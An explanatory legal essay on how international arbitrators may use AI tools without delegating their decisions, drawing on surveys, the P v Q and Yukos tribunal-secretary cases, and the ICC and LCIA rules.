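# Human control over decisions when AI tools are used in international arbitration

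## How international arbitration works and where AI tools enter it

International arbitration is a private way of settling disputes, mostly commercial ones, between parties from different countries. The parties agree to let one or three arbitrators, whom they help choose, decide the dispute instead of a national court. The arbitrators form the arbitral tribunal, and their written decision, the award, binds both sides. Lawyers and arbitrators now use artificial intelligence at almost every stage to search evidence, find case law, summarise long filings and draft text. Most people in the field accept much of this help, but most also hold that a human must make the decision. The difficulty is telling where the help ends and the decision begins, which requires knowing how a case runs.

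### A dispute from clause to award

Suppose a Norwegian company sells twelve high-pressure pumps to a desalination plant in Chile. Neither side wants disputes heard in the other's home courts, so the contract contains an arbitration clause that sends any dispute to three arbitrators under the rules of the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA), with London as the seat. A clause that mentions only "arbitration in London" generally names a place and may not bring in the LCIA, according to a guide to LCIA cases on Mondaq, a legal publishing site.

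Eight months after delivery, the pumps corrode. The plant blames the steel and withholds the last $9 million, while the pump maker says the plant's filters are at fault. The pump maker sends the LCIA a £1,950 registration fee and a Request for Arbitration that identifies the parties, the arbitration clause, the contract and the claim. The case begins only when the LCIA has received both, and the plant then has 28 days to respond.

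The LCIA is an arbitral institution, a body that administers cases under its own rules. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) in Paris runs another. Despite its name, the LCIA is not a court and will not decide who is right about the steel. Within it, a body called the LCIA Court appoints the arbitrators after checking their independence, impartiality and availability. The LCIA Court also rules on challenges to arbitrators and on costs, while a Secretariat handles daily administration. The tribunal decides whether it has jurisdiction, how the case will proceed, and who wins.

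Under this contract, each side nominates one arbitrator and the LCIA Court selects the third, who presides. The pump maker nominates a retired commercial judge, and the plant nominates a lawyer who trained as an engineer. The arbitrators set a timetable, and in some arbitrations they and the parties also sign terms of reference, which record the claims, the issues and the applicable rules. The arbitrators may appoint a tribunal secretary, often a younger lawyer, who assists under their supervision and has no vote. Over the next year, the parties file long submissions, thousands of emails and maintenance logs, witness statements, and reports from two corrosion experts who disagree. After a hearing, the arbitrators deliberate in private and write an award with reasons.

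### Chosen people, and almost no appeal

The plant nominated an engineer-lawyer because it wanted that person's judgement on corrosion. Choosing the decision-maker is one of the main attractions of arbitration over litigation, where the court assigns the judge. Because the parties chose them, arbitrators have a personal mandate, a duty to decide the case themselves. The non-delegation rule follows from this duty. An arbitrator may take help, including from a secretary, but may not hand the decision to anyone or anything else. Cameron (2026), in *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated*, quotes a fellow arbitrator in California on why the rule extends to the written reasons: "The parties have bargained for those reasons, not for AI's."

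The arbitrators' power comes from the parties' agreement, but the law of the seat limits how they use it, as Gabriel and Latzel point out in *AI-Assisted Arbitrators*. The seat is the arbitration's legal home, which need not be where anyone meets. The pump hearing could take place in Madrid or by video and the seat would still be London, so the English Arbitration Act would apply and the English courts would supervise.

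If the plant loses, it can ask those courts to annul the award, which is called setting it aside. The grounds for this are narrow and mostly concern the tribunal's authority and the fairness of the procedure. If the award stands and the plant still refuses to pay, the pump maker can ask a court in Chile, where the plant has its assets, to enforce the award. The court would apply the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty with 172 state parties under which courts enforce foreign awards unless one of a few grounds for refusal applies.

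A judge does not consider at either stage whether the tribunal was right about the steel. English law is unusual in allowing some appeals on points of law, but parties who adopt the LCIA Rules waive that right in advance. If the arbitrators make an honest mistake about the corrosion evidence after a fair hearing, the award still stands.

Users of arbitration value awards that are final and directly enforceable. In the *International Dispute Resolution Survey* of Alexander, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at the Singapore International Dispute Resolution Academy, 96% of respondents who had used arbitration rated direct enforceability as important or crucial in choosing it, and finality ranked beside it at the top. But such awards leave the parties with little protection except the integrity of the process, meaning that the people they chose read the case and made up their own minds. In April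 2026, the Superior Court of Québec annulled an award in which AI had invented every citation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Artificial Intelligence In The Hearing Room* (2026), a law firm's review of current practice, stresses that the legal error alone would not have been enough. The court annulled the award because AI, and not the arbitrator, had drafted all of the reasoning.

### Tools that find text and tools that write it

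The older AI tools in arbitration help lawyers find existing documents. In technology-assisted review, lawyers mark a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant. The software learns from the sample and ranks the remaining documents by likely relevance, and the lawyers read the highest-ranked first. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer traces the method's history in the courts to a 2012 New York case and a 2016 English case, and regards it as largely uncontroversial. The software can miss an important document, such as a maintenance log, but it cannot fabricate one.

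Generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, composes new text from statistically likely sequences of words. Someone who asks it whether the plant's filter records show a breach of the warranty conditions gets paragraphs of argument, which can be fluent but false. Output that looks authoritative but is wrong, such as a citation to a case that does not exist, is called a hallucination. The same tool may also answer the same question differently when asked again, which makes its work hard to audit.

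The two kinds are getting harder to tell apart in practice. Alexander and colleagues describe how the legal database Jus Mundi launched a research agent in September 2025 that searches arbitral materials and then writes a structured answer with references. Kluwer Arbitration, another database, added conversational search and AI summaries two months later, and in January 2026 the ICC's dispute resolution library became accessible through Jus Mundi's tool. A lawyer who thinks of using these features as looking something up is reading text that AI wrote.

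Counsel start using AI before there is a tribunal. One lawyer interviewed for White & Case and Queen Mary University of London's *2025 International Arbitration Survey* (2025) had used a tool to analyse arbitrators' résumés and list candidates faster. In the pump case, the lawyers on both sides would next use retrieval tools to search the emails and logs, then generative tools to build chronologies, condense witness statements and search for precedents. A&O Shearman's *Generative AI And International Arbitration* (2026), a report of a panel discussion in Hong Kong, also mentions using AI for first drafts of submissions, expert reports and valuation models. Other tools forecast outcomes from past cases, which might help the plant decide whether to settle.

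Arbitrators can use much the same software, but later and out of the parties' sight. Gabriel and Latzel mention using it to summarise the procedural history and each side's key arguments, master a large file, do legal research, and check the arbitrator's own reasoning. The Hong Kong panel also listed first drafts of the procedural sections of awards as an existing use. Some arbitral institutions use AI too. Wolters Kluwer's *Are Arbitral Institutions Using Artificial Intelligence?*, an early survey, found four that had adopted it, one of which used it to scrutinise draft awards and generate portions of them.

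Whether a lawyer or an arbitrator uses an AI tool matters more than which software they use. If the plant's lawyers file a brief with a bad AI summary in it, the pump maker's lawyers have every reason to find the mistake and will tell the tribunal. If the bad summary is in an arbitrator's private notes, neither side's lawyers can see it to challenge it.

### How many people use these tools

The field's most quoted figures come from the Queen Mary survey. Its researchers collected 2,402 questionnaires between October and December 2024 and interviewed 117 people. Of the respondents, 35% were private-practice counsel, 17% were full-time arbitrators and 14% split their time equally between the two roles. The rest included institution staff, academics and in-house lawyers. The researchers asked about six tasks.

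| Task | Had used AI for it in the past five years | Expect to in the next five |
|---|---|---|
| Factual and legal research | 64% | 91% |
| Document review | 59% | 90% |
| Data analytics | 56% | 91% |
| Drafting correspondence | 41% | 75% |
| Evaluating legal arguments | 29% | 69% |
| Drafting submissions | 28% | 66% |

The 64% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts everyone who did not answer "never". Of all respondents, 46% used AI for research "sometimes" and only 18% used it often or almost always. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report the figure as a share of "practitioners", but it doesn't give a rate for any one profession, since the published figures for use pool counsel and arbitrators with academics and administrators. The answers are also two years old. Still, use has fairly clearly been rising, as 68% of respondents in the 2018 edition never or rarely used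 AI, compared with 59% in 2021.

The best figures on arbitrators alone come from a neighbouring field, labour arbitration. Katz and Gough (2025), in *Generative AI and the National Academy of Arbitrators*, surveyed members of a North American body of labour arbitrators in late 2024, and 87% of the 219 who replied did not use AI in their work as neutrals. Cameron compares the remaining 13% with an American Bar Association survey in which 31% of lawyers used generative AI in 2025. The comparison is suggestive, but labour arbitrators handle different cases from the pump tribunal, and Cameron, a member of the academy's AI study group, puts the members' average age well over 70. Arbitrators may also underreport their use, because people who suspect that a practice is improper have a reason to keep quiet about it. When Cameron polled 15 arbitrators in Southern California, only one said they actively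 used AI, for summaries, and none said they drafted awards with it.

The newer Singapore survey, by Alexander and colleagues, questioned only lawyers and their clients, not arbitrators. It gathered 276 responses from 25 countries during 2025, and 76% of those who answered on arbitration called generative AI useful or extremely useful. Among those who had used it, 89% had used drafting and document-generation tools and only 35% had used AI-powered legal research tools. This seems to reverse the order in the Queen Mary survey, where research came first and drafting submissions last, but the difference may come from the questions. The Singapore survey asked about types of tool and gave ChatGPT as its example of generative AI, so a lawyer who used a chatbot to polish an email or look for a precedent may well have ticked the drafting box. The sample is also small, since just over half of the respondents,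 about 150 people, had used arbitration.

In July 2026, CMS's *AI in Arbitration* (2026) reported that an ICC task force had launched a survey of how practitioners, arbitrators and institutions use AI. The survey may provide better evidence, but its results had not appeared by early December.

### What people will accept from an arbitrator

The Queen Mary survey also asked which tasks an arbitrator may properly give to AI, assuming that the tribunal oversees the process and reviews the output. Among respondents, 77% approved of using AI to calculate damages and costs, 66% to summarise submissions or evidence, and 60% to draft the procedural parts of awards. Only 31% approved of using it to assess the merits or accuracy of the parties' filings, and 23% to draft the reasoning. At least four in five arbitrators and at least four in five counsel objected to AI-drafted reasons. In the 2015 edition,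 75% of respondents accepted that a tribunal secretary could draft procedural orders and the non-substantive parts of awards, so people were somewhat more willing to trust a junior lawyer with that work then than they are to trust AI with it now.

These answers imply that a task is, roughly, assistive if it informs the tribunal without weighing the case for it, such as a search, a translation, or a chronology that someone then checks. The idea works well at the extremes. Mondaq's *Can Arbitrators Ask Artificial Intelligence For Its View On Legal Issues?* contrasts an arbitrator who asks AI to find authorities on limitation clauses, which is close to ordinary research, with one who asks which party has the stronger argument.

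Summaries fall in between, because an AI summary can affect the decision even when the arbitrator writes all of the reasoning. Suppose the plant's final submission runs to 400 pages, and its best point is a footnote showing that the pump maker's own manual allowed unfiltered seawater for the first month. An AI summary omits the footnote. The arbitrator finds the summary sensible, skims the original and decides for the pump maker. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks parties should worry more about this than about outright delegation. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking, makes it more likely. One interviewee in the Queen Mary survey went further, saying that summarising the facts is already part of the thinking that leads to a decision. Quantum experts interviewed for the survey had similar doubts about using AI for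 damages calculations, although that use was popular, because they could not check the method inside the tool.

No general rule of international arbitration forbids arbitrators from asking AI legal questions. Much of the specific guidance is soft law, which binds only if the parties agree to it or the tribunal adopts it. Arbitrators also have an older duty to decide cases personally, which dates from a time when only people could help them. An arbitrator can write every word of an award and still miss the losing side's best point because an AI tool left it out, which raises the question of what work arbitrators must do themselves.

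## The rule that arbitrators must decide for themselves

Most of the law on that question comes from disputes about tribunal secretaries. A presiding arbitrator with many cases needs someone to keep the files in order, remind the parties of deadlines and find the judgments that counsel cite. The secretary often comes from the arbitrator's own firm, and nobody objects to this administrative work. But *How the ICC's 2026 rules formalise tribunal secretary role*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes the worry that a secretary who also summarises the evidence and drafts the award becomes a "fourth arbitrator" whom the parties never chose.

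Neither the ICC nor the LCIA has a rule in force that mentions AI. A party who objects to an arbitrator's use of AI therefore has to rely largely on the provisions on tribunal secretaries and the judgments about them.

### The ICC's list of tasks

Under Article 44 of the ICC's *2026 Arbitration Rules* (2026), a tribunal may, after consulting the parties, appoint a secretary to work under its direction and control, but it may not delegate its decision-making authority. The secretary must meet the same standards of independence, impartiality and confidentiality as an arbitrator, and must sign a statement to that effect before being appointed.

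The ICC used to keep such provisions in its guidance, and moving them into the rules made them binding. Pinsent Masons also write that the new rules give each party a veto over the appointment. This seems wrong, since Article 44 requires only consultation and the ICC's current guidance has no veto either.

The ICC (2026) issued its Note to parties and tribunals on 1 June 2026. Under paragraph 209, secretaries act on the tribunal's instructions and under its "strict and continuous supervision", and the tribunal is responsible for their conduct throughout. Under paragraph 210, the tribunal may "under no circumstances" delegate its decision-making functions. A secretary's memorandum does not release the arbitrators from their duty to review the file personally.

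Paragraph 211 lists what a secretary may do. Much of it is clerical, such as sending letters, organising hearings, finding documents and taking minutes, including at the tribunal's private deliberations. The rest needs a lawyer:

- drafting procedural orders and the factual portions of an award (the history of the proceedings, the chronology and the summary of each side's position), which the tribunal must then review itself
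- legal research
- checking citations, dates and cross-references, and correcting errors of calculation

Paragraph 212 bars a secretary from interfering with direct communication among the arbitrators, or between them and the parties. Under paragraph 213, a tribunal that is unsure whether a task is permissible should contact the ICC's Secretariat.

The tribunal's reasoning on who is right does not appear on the list, so the natural reading is that the arbitrators must write it. But the list begins with "such as", which leaves room for other tasks, and paragraph 210 refers to the tribunal's duty to review the file personally "and/or" draft its decisions itself. Taken literally, this would let arbitrators who had read everything leave the drafting to someone else. The wording is probably careless, because there would be little point in mentioning only the factual portions of an award if a secretary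 could draft the rest too. But the Note is guidance, and a party that challenged an award because the arbitrators had not written the reasoning themselves could expect the other side to contest the point.

### The LCIA's reliance on consent

Article 14.8 of the LCIA's rules (2020) prohibits delegation in almost the same words. A tribunal may under no circumstances delegate its decision-making function to a secretary, and it remains responsible for the standard of the secretary's work. The two institutions' rules on consent differ, however. An LCIA tribunal may use a secretary only once all the parties have agreed to the person, the tasks and any hourly rate, and it must ask again if it wants to add a task later. A party that does not object within a reasonable time set by the tribunal is deemed to have agreed.

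LCIA secretaries must also declare in writing any circumstances likely to raise doubts about their impartiality, and must keep disclosing new ones until the case ends. The parties can challenge a secretary much as they would an arbitrator, and the tribunal can remove a secretary at its discretion.

These articles do not list permitted tasks. The LCIA's guidance note does not endorse any task as necessarily appropriate, but it suggests some that a tribunal might propose to the parties, including summarising submissions, reviewing authorities and preparing first drafts of awards. The arbitrators must give specific instructions, supervise the work and comply with the applicable law.

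In the pump case, the tribunal might propose a secretary whose tasks include writing a first draft of the award. The pump maker agrees, and the plant's lawyers miss the deadline to object. The plant has then consented to let someone it knows only from a CV write the first version of the finding on the steel's corrosion. If the contract had named the ICC, the secretary could have drafted the chronology and the summary of each side's case, but not that finding.

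| | ICC | LCIA |
|---|---|---|
| Parties' say over the person | The tribunal must consult them | All must approve, but silence counts as approval |
| Source of the permitted tasks | The ICC's list, which is guidance | The parties' agreement to the tribunal's proposal |
| First draft of the tribunal's reasoning | Not on the list | Possible if the parties agreed to it |
| Payment for the secretary's time | The arbitrators pay | The parties pay any agreed hourly rate; £100 to £250 is generally reasonable |
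| Challenge by a party | No procedure in Article 44 or the Note | Same procedure as for an arbitrator, with necessary changes |

The difference in who pays for secretaries affects how arbitrators behave. An ICC arbitrator who gives a secretary more work must bear the cost, whereas an LCIA arbitrator can pass it on to the parties if they accepted the rate.

The LCIA used to be stricter about drafting by tribunal secretaries. In 2015 it told them to limit themselves to tasks such as organising papers, highlighting legal authorities and keeping chronologies. It revised that guidance in October 2017 and stated expressly that a tribunal may never delegate its fundamental decision-making function. The law firm HFW reads the revision as a direct reaction to an English case that began when an arbitrator sent an email to the wrong person.

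### An email to the wrong person

In *P v Q & Ors*, the English High Court judge Popplewell (2017) described an LCIA arbitration over a joint venture, without naming anyone involved. The chairman had appointed a secretary, a qualified lawyer, with the parties' agreement. In March 2016 P's lawyers wrote to the tribunal about document production and asked for more time. The chairman meant to forward their message to the secretary with the question "Your reaction to this latest from [Claimant]?", but he sent it to a paralegal at P's law firm.

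P's lawyers asked for the tribunal's internal correspondence, and the tribunal refused. P then asked the LCIA to remove all three arbitrators. Three experienced arbitrators heard the challenge for the LCIA and rejected every complaint about delegation, but they removed the chairman over remarks at a conference that raised doubts about his impartiality. P went to court to remove the other two.

Apart from the email, P's evidence was the time records for three procedural decisions:

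| Decision | Secretary | Chairman | The two co-arbitrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing documents with another tribunal | 9 hours | 8.6 hours | 3 and 1.5 hours |
| Refusing to pause the case | 14 hours | 10 hours | 2 and 4.75 hours |
| Compliance with document production | 33 hours | 45 hours | 10 and 13.5 hours |

P argued that the gap between the co-arbitrators' hours and the secretary's could only mean that they had left their work to the secretary. Popplewell thought the hours proved very little. The first decision mostly recorded what the parties had already agreed. The third ran to more than 60 pages, but most of it summarised arguments, which is proper work for a secretary and takes time. The secretary's hours hardly matter if the arbitrators spent long enough on the decisions themselves. The chairman explained that the email had only asked for a status update, and the judge saw no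 reason to doubt it.

Popplewell held that using a secretary must not involve any arbitrator "abrogating or impairing his non-delegable and personal decision-making function". Each arbitrator must bring independent judgment to the decision, take account of both sides' submissions and use reasonable diligence. An arbitrator who does this may hear other people's views, as judges do with their law clerks. So it is not improper delegation to have a secretary analyse submissions and draft procedural orders, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Even asking for the secretary's opinion on the merits of a procedural application is not necessarily improper.

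His recommendation was stricter than his ruling. He wrote that it is best practice to avoid giving secretaries any task that could amount to expressing a view on the substance of what the tribunal must decide, because such views may influence an arbitrator more than they should. He thought this danger might be greater for arbitrators with no judicial background. But ignoring this advice is not in itself a failure to conduct the case properly, so quoting only the recommendation makes English law sound stricter than it is.

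Other features also made the case easy to dismiss. It concerned procedural rulings, not an award. Under the English Arbitration Act, P had to show substantial injustice as well as misconduct, and a loss of confidence in the arbitrators was not enough. By the time of the hearing, a reconstituted tribunal had reconsidered all three decisions without the secretary and confirmed them. Popplewell did not have to say what would happen if a secretary had drafted the reasons for deciding who won.

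P had also asked the court for the arbitrators' documents. Bird & Bird's *English court rules on the role of tribunal secretaries* reports that, in that earlier ruling, the court concluded that arbitrators would have to disclose documents only in the very rarest of cases, if ever. A party who suspects delegation must therefore usually prove it without the arbitrators' documents.

### The Yukos assistant

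The dispute over the Yukos awards concerned the reasons for deciding who won. Three former shareholders of Yukos, a Russian oil company, claimed that Russia had expropriated their investment in breach of the Energy Charter Treaty. In 2014 a tribunal seated in The Hague ordered Russia to pay them about $50 billion. The tribunal had two secretaries and an assistant, a lawyer named Valasek, whom it had introduced to the parties as a contact for their enquiries.

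Russia asked the Dutch courts to set the awards aside, partly because of Valasek's role. Valasek worked 3,006 hours on the case, 2,625 of them after the hearings on jurisdiction, according to *The challenge of the Yukos award* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2015). Russia applied hourly rates of €250 to €325 for him and €750 to €850 for each arbitrator, and argued that he had spent more time on the case than any of them. The arbitrators averaged 1,661 hours each, according to the lawyers Puertas and Álvarez in *The Yukos Appeal Decision on the Role of Arbitral Tribunal's Secretaries*. Russia argued that organising the file could not explain the gap, because the two secretaries had billed another 5,232 hours for that sort of work.

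Russia also hired two linguists, who used software to compare the awards with earlier writings by Valasek and the three arbitrators. They looked at the chapters on preliminary objections, liability and the amount of damages. Both were more than 95% certain that Valasek had written a large part of the text. One put his share at 60–70% or more, and the other at 41% or more.

A first court annulled the awards in 2016 because it thought the tribunal had no jurisdiction. The Hague Court of Appeal reversed that in February 2020 and so had to consider Valasek's role. As Puertas and Álvarez explain, the court assumed that he had contributed significantly to those chapters, without deciding whether the linguists were right, and still found no breach that could justify annulment. Linguists can show who probably wrote a passage, but not whether he wrote it on his own authority or on the arbitrators'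 instructions and under their responsibility. The hours he worked did not settle the matter either, since structuring the material in a case of that size takes a great deal of time.

Russia then proposed distinguishing memoranda, which an assistant might write, from the decisive parts of an award, which the arbitrators must write. The court rejected this distinction. Its test was whether the arbitrators had checked the text for correctness and completeness and chosen to take responsibility for it, with or without amending it. Russia had not shown that they accepted Valasek's drafts indiscriminately. The court found that the tribunal had failed to tell the parties fully what Valasek would do, but it did not consider this serious enough to annul the awards.

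Dutch law sets a high threshold for annulling an award because a tribunal breached its mandate. Vlas (2021), the advocate general who advised the Supreme Court on the appeal, explained that the breach must be sufficiently serious, and that the decisive factor is whether compliance would have changed the outcome. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021) dismissed Russia's complaint about the assistant with abbreviated reasons, so the appeal court's judgment is still the fullest Dutch account of the point. The rest of the case continued for four more years over an allegation that the shareholders had committed fraud in the arbitration. *Dutch Supreme Court maintains Yukos awards in final ruling* (Wilts, 2025) reports that the Supreme Court has now rejected Russia's last appeal.

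The Hague court's approach is coherent, but it requires a losing party to produce evidence it can almost never get. When Russia asked for even a rough breakdown of Valasek's tasks, the tribunal and the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administered the case, refused because deliberations are confidential. The Hague court declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal. Puertas and Álvarez think the judgment is sound but argue that tribunals should describe in general terms what their secretaries do, and that the secrecy of deliberations is not a good reason to withhold this.

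### Why drafting and deciding run together

Suppose the pump tribunal deliberates after the hearing and agrees that the plant wins because the steel was below grade. The presiding arbitrator asks the secretary to write this up. Halfway through, the secretary notices that the plant's expert sampled only two of the twelve pumps. The secretary could leave this out, raise it with the arbitrators, or write a paragraph explaining why two samples are enough. If the paragraph is persuasive, the arbitrators will probably read it, agree and sign. They chose the winner, but the secretary supplied one of the reasons, and they never had to consider the problem before seeing the secretary's answer to it.

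The ICC's list implies that arbitrators should write the reasoning themselves. The best argument for this rule is that people often discover while writing that a conclusion does not hold, and someone who reviews a finished draft can miss a gap that the drafter glossed over. Polkinghorne and Rosenberg, two practitioners whose 2014 proposal Puertas and Álvarez discuss, would apply the same rule at every institution and bar secretaries from drafting any substantive portion of an award.

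However, a ban on delegated drafting does not ensure that arbitrators think for themselves. An arbitrator could adopt a secretary's memorandum on liability wholesale and retype it, which would satisfy Polkinghorne and Rosenberg's first limit but defeat its purpose. The Hague court recognised this when it refused to distinguish memoranda from draft text. Every ICC tribunal must also send its draft award to the ICC's Court, which, like the LCIA's, does not decide disputes. The Court may draw the arbitrators' attention to points of substance but leaves them free to decide. Hearing an outsider's view on the merits therefore cannot be enough in itself to invalidate a decision.

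Practitioners disagree about which tasks arbitrators may delegate to a secretary. Popplewell quotes a 2012 survey, conducted for a guide by the International Council for Commercial Arbitration, in which 68.8% of respondents would let a secretary do legal research, 60.2% draft procedural orders, 45.2% draft parts of the award and 38.7% analyse the parties' submissions. The low figure for analysis is odd, since nobody can summarise a submission well without analysing it. Respondents may have been reacting to the word "analysing", which sounds more like judging than "drafting" does.

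Puertas and Álvarez draw two safeguards from the Yukos judgment. The arbitrators should guide the secretary before drafting starts and scrutinise the draft afterwards. The first safeguard probably matters more. The co-arbitrators in P v Q told the LCIA that they had read the papers and formed a preliminary view before they received the chairman's drafts, so they had something to compare the drafts with. An arbitrator who first meets the issues in someone else's polished draft has much less to compare it with. The parties cannot normally see whether an arbitrator formed a view before reading the draft.

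### From the secretary to the machine

Both the English and the Dutch judges asked what the arbitrators did with the help they received, so on their reasoning it should make little difference whether the help comes from a person or a program. An arbitrator who reads the file, forms a view and checks a draft line by line has decided the case, but one who signs a draft unread has not. This is the sensible starting point for AI, and it explains why lawyers compare AI tools to human assistants.

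But the courts were judging arbitrators who had human secretaries. Popplewell found nothing wrong in P v Q partly because the parties had agreed to a secretary and knew who it was, and partly because the chairman described working closely with that person. A secretary has a name and a CV, signs a declaration of independence, and must be a lawyer or at least someone the tribunal is willing to put in front of the parties. If the proposed secretary used to work for the pump maker's law firm, the plant's lawyers can find out and object. Neither Article 44 nor the LCIA's articles require an arbitrator to give the parties similar notice of a chatbot, because both refer to a person who can sign a statement. The nearest equivalent to a conflict of interest in software would be a slant in its training data, which arbitrators could not declare because they would not know about it.

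Secretaries are also answerable for their work, though more in practice than in law. The ICC's rules exclude liability for anyone the tribunal appoints, as far as the applicable law allows, and the arbitrators are responsible for the secretary's conduct, so a wronged party would probably get nothing by suing the secretary. But the presiding arbitrator can ask why the summary left out the footnote about unfiltered seawater, and the secretary, who read the manual, can explain. A good secretary may raise the footnote without being asked. A chatbot will also produce an explanation on request, but that explanation is more generated text and may have nothing to do with why the footnote was left out. A secretary who invents a precedent is also unlikely to be appointed again, which is a strong reason not to invent one.

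AI tools have some advantages over human assistants. A chatbot has no former colleagues at either law firm, no hope of being appointed in a later case and no ambition to act as a "fourth arbitrator". An arbitrator may also find it easier to discard its draft than to ask a tired associate to start again. These advantages would count for more if the parties could see how the arbitrator was using the tool.

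The existing safeguards against delegation are much weaker when an arbitrator drafts with AI instead of a secretary. The challenges in P v Q and Yukos depended heavily on time records. If a secretary bills 2,625 hours for drafting, a party can at least ask what the hours were for, but a program can draft the same chapters in an afternoon without any sign of it in the costs. The arbitrator's prompts may be logged, and the log would be far better evidence than any timesheet, but a court that protects a tribunal's emails would presumably protect its prompts as well. The ICC's rule on payment is also less effective, since an arbitrator who must pay a secretary out of the fee has a reason to limit the secretary's work, while a software subscription costs almost nothing by comparison.

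The gap is widest for the other members of the tribunal. Popplewell held that co-arbitrators need not supervise how an experienced chairman uses a secretary unless something alerts them to a problem. But they at least know that the secretary exists, while the plant's nominee in the pump case might not know that the presiding arbitrator had used a chatbot. On Popplewell's reasoning, a nominee who had studied the submissions and honestly agreed with the draft would have done nothing wrong by signing it, even if the chatbot had written every word about the steel.

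## What the ICC and the LCIA have said about AI

The ICC revised its arbitration rules in 2026 and left AI out of them. As of early December 2026, the LCIA was still revising its own rules and had asked its users what the new text should do about AI.

| | ICC | LCIA |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in force | 2026 Rules, no mention of AI | 2020 Rules, no mention of AI |
| Guidance on using AI | None | None |
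| In preparation | A protocol from a task force on AI | New rules, with AI among the topics under review |
| Timing | Soon, according to a task force member | Draft due in late 2026, final rules in 2027 |

### The ICC's 2026 Rules

The ICC's new rules govern cases that began on or after 1 June 2026, unless the parties chose an earlier version. The Note that the ICC issued the same day is far more detailed, but its guidance on running a case mentions AI only once, in a paragraph on personal data (paragraph 76) that lists the EU's AI Act next to its data protection law, the GDPR. The ICC's web page *Practice notes, Forms and Checklists* offers a checklist for virtual hearings and a model clause on data protection, but nothing on AI.

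Article 12(8) requires ICC arbitrators to keep the case confidential, with a few exceptions, and paragraph 80 of the Note requires tribunals and parties to take reasonable security measures. An arbitrator who pasted the pump maker's witness statements into a free public chatbot would probably breach both. But an arbitrator could let a secure, private model decide the case without breaching either.

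### Four general articles

Wolters Kluwer's *The New ICC Rules Are Not Silent About Their Own AI Silence*, a post on the publisher's arbitration blog, argues that the ICC already regulates AI without naming it. The argument rests on four articles:

- Article 20: where the Rules are silent, the parties may agree on rules for the proceedings, and if they do not, the tribunal chooses them.
- Article 23(2): after consulting the parties, the tribunal adopts procedural measures. These may include techniques from the ICC Secretariat's guidance notes, taking into account the work of the ICC's Commission on Arbitration and ADR (alternative dispute resolution).
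- Article 37(3): when the ICC Court reviews a draft award, it considers, as far as practicable, whether the award will be valid and enforceable and whether it meets the mandatory law of the seat.
- Article 46: on any matter the Rules do not expressly cover, the Court and the tribunal must respect the spirit of the Rules and make "every effort" to produce an award that courts will enforce.

The ICC Rules do not cover AI, so Article 46 applies to it. If an arbitrator uses generative AI without telling anyone or checking what it produced, and this creates a real risk of annulment, the arbitrator has already fallen short of the "every effort" that Article 46 requires. On this view, the ICC would not need to amend the Rules.

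The post argues that Article 46 governs every matter the Rules leave out, and that AI is such a matter. This is a good answer to the objection that the article is a general clause nobody wrote with AI in mind, but it does much less to show that the article requires arbitrators to check AI output. The duty is to produce an enforceable award, so what it requires depends on what courts will annul an award for. If a chatbot writes the whole finding on the corroded steel, it cites only real cases, and nobody finds out, the award is enforceable, and it is hard to say which effort the arbitrator failed to make.

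The other half of Article 46, on the spirit of the Rules, seems a better basis for limiting AI. Article 44 bars a tribunal from delegating its decision to a secretary, and the spirit of that article clearly does not allow delegation to a program either. On this reading, ICC tribunals may not delegate their decisions to AI, even when doing so would not put the award at risk. The reading does not create a duty to disclose the use of AI or specify which tasks AI may perform.

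Articles 20 and 23(2) only give people the power to make rules about AI for a particular case, and they fit the parties' use of AI better than the tribunal's. Article 20 concerns "the proceedings before the arbitral tribunal", which may not include an arbitrator's work alone on a draft. Under Article 23(5) the parties undertake to comply with the tribunal's orders, but a tribunal that orders itself to disclose its AI use is largely relying on its own good faith. Wolters Kluwer partly concedes the point, describing the framework these provisions create as "complete" but "simply empty".

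A party that discovers an arbitrator let an AI tool make the decision has some remedies under the Rules. It can challenge the arbitrator for lack of impartiality or independence "or otherwise" within 30 days of learning the facts. The Court can also start replacement proceedings itself if it considers that an arbitrator may not be carrying out the role in accordance with the Rules. A party that learns of a breach and continues without objecting loses the right to complain. A lawyer who hears an arbitrator mention a chatbot summary at a hearing therefore has to decide quickly whether to object in front of the person who will decide the case.

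### Scrutiny of draft awards

The post treats Article 37 as the ICC's distinctive advantage, because no ICC tribunal may issue an award until the ICC Court has approved its form. A draft goes first to the Counsel whose team has followed the case, and then to the Secretary General or one of two senior colleagues. Three members of the Court then review it and must all agree. If they don't, the draft goes to a Special Committee of at least seven members, which decides by majority. Special Committees also review drafts with a dissenting opinion and cases that involve a state, and a Court member generally writes a report on these. In expedited cases a single member may be enough. Most drafts take three to four weeks.

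The Court can insist on changes of form, but its comments on substance do not bind the tribunal.

Suppose the pump contract had named the ICC, and a chatbot wrote most of the presiding arbitrator's draft. If the draft cites a precedent that does not exist, the Counsel might notice that neither side mentioned it and look it up. Scrutiny can plausibly catch this kind of mistake, which led to the Québec annulment. If the draft cites only real cases and its account of the corrosion is coherent, the reviewers will just see a good draft. The Note's section on scrutiny includes no step for finding out how a draft was written, and reviewers do not sit in on the deliberations. A fluent AI draft may well attract fewer comments than a clumsy one that an arbitrator wrote unaided.

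The same goes for the omitted footnote about unfiltered seawater. A reviewer can see from the award alone that a conclusion lacks support, but would have to know the submissions almost as well as the tribunal should to notice that the award leaves out the losing side's best point.

The ICC holds some evidence that the parties lack. Its Secretariat periodically asks arbitrators to describe the tasks they have performed and estimate the hours spent on each. A report of six hours on a 200-page draft would raise questions, and the Court may consider diligence, time spent and the quality of the draft when it sets the fee. But the ICC collects these reports to set fees, and in P v Q, where a party put evidence of hours before a judge, it proved little.

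The ICC's payment rules also reward speed. The ICC expects a tribunal of three to submit a draft award within three months of the last hearing or submission, and a sole arbitrator to do so within two. If a draft is late without a good excuse, the arbitrators can lose 5% to 10% of their fees at first, and 20% or more once ten months have passed. The Court may raise the fees of a tribunal that works fast. These rules are a reasonable response to slow awards, but they give a busy arbitrator a financial reason to use whatever drafting method is fastest.

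The 2026 Rules add a highly expedited procedure that parties can use if they all agree. A sole arbitrator must decide the case within three months of the first case management conference. The parties may also agree to an award without reasons. The Court would then have no reasoning to review, whether a person or an AI tool had produced the award.

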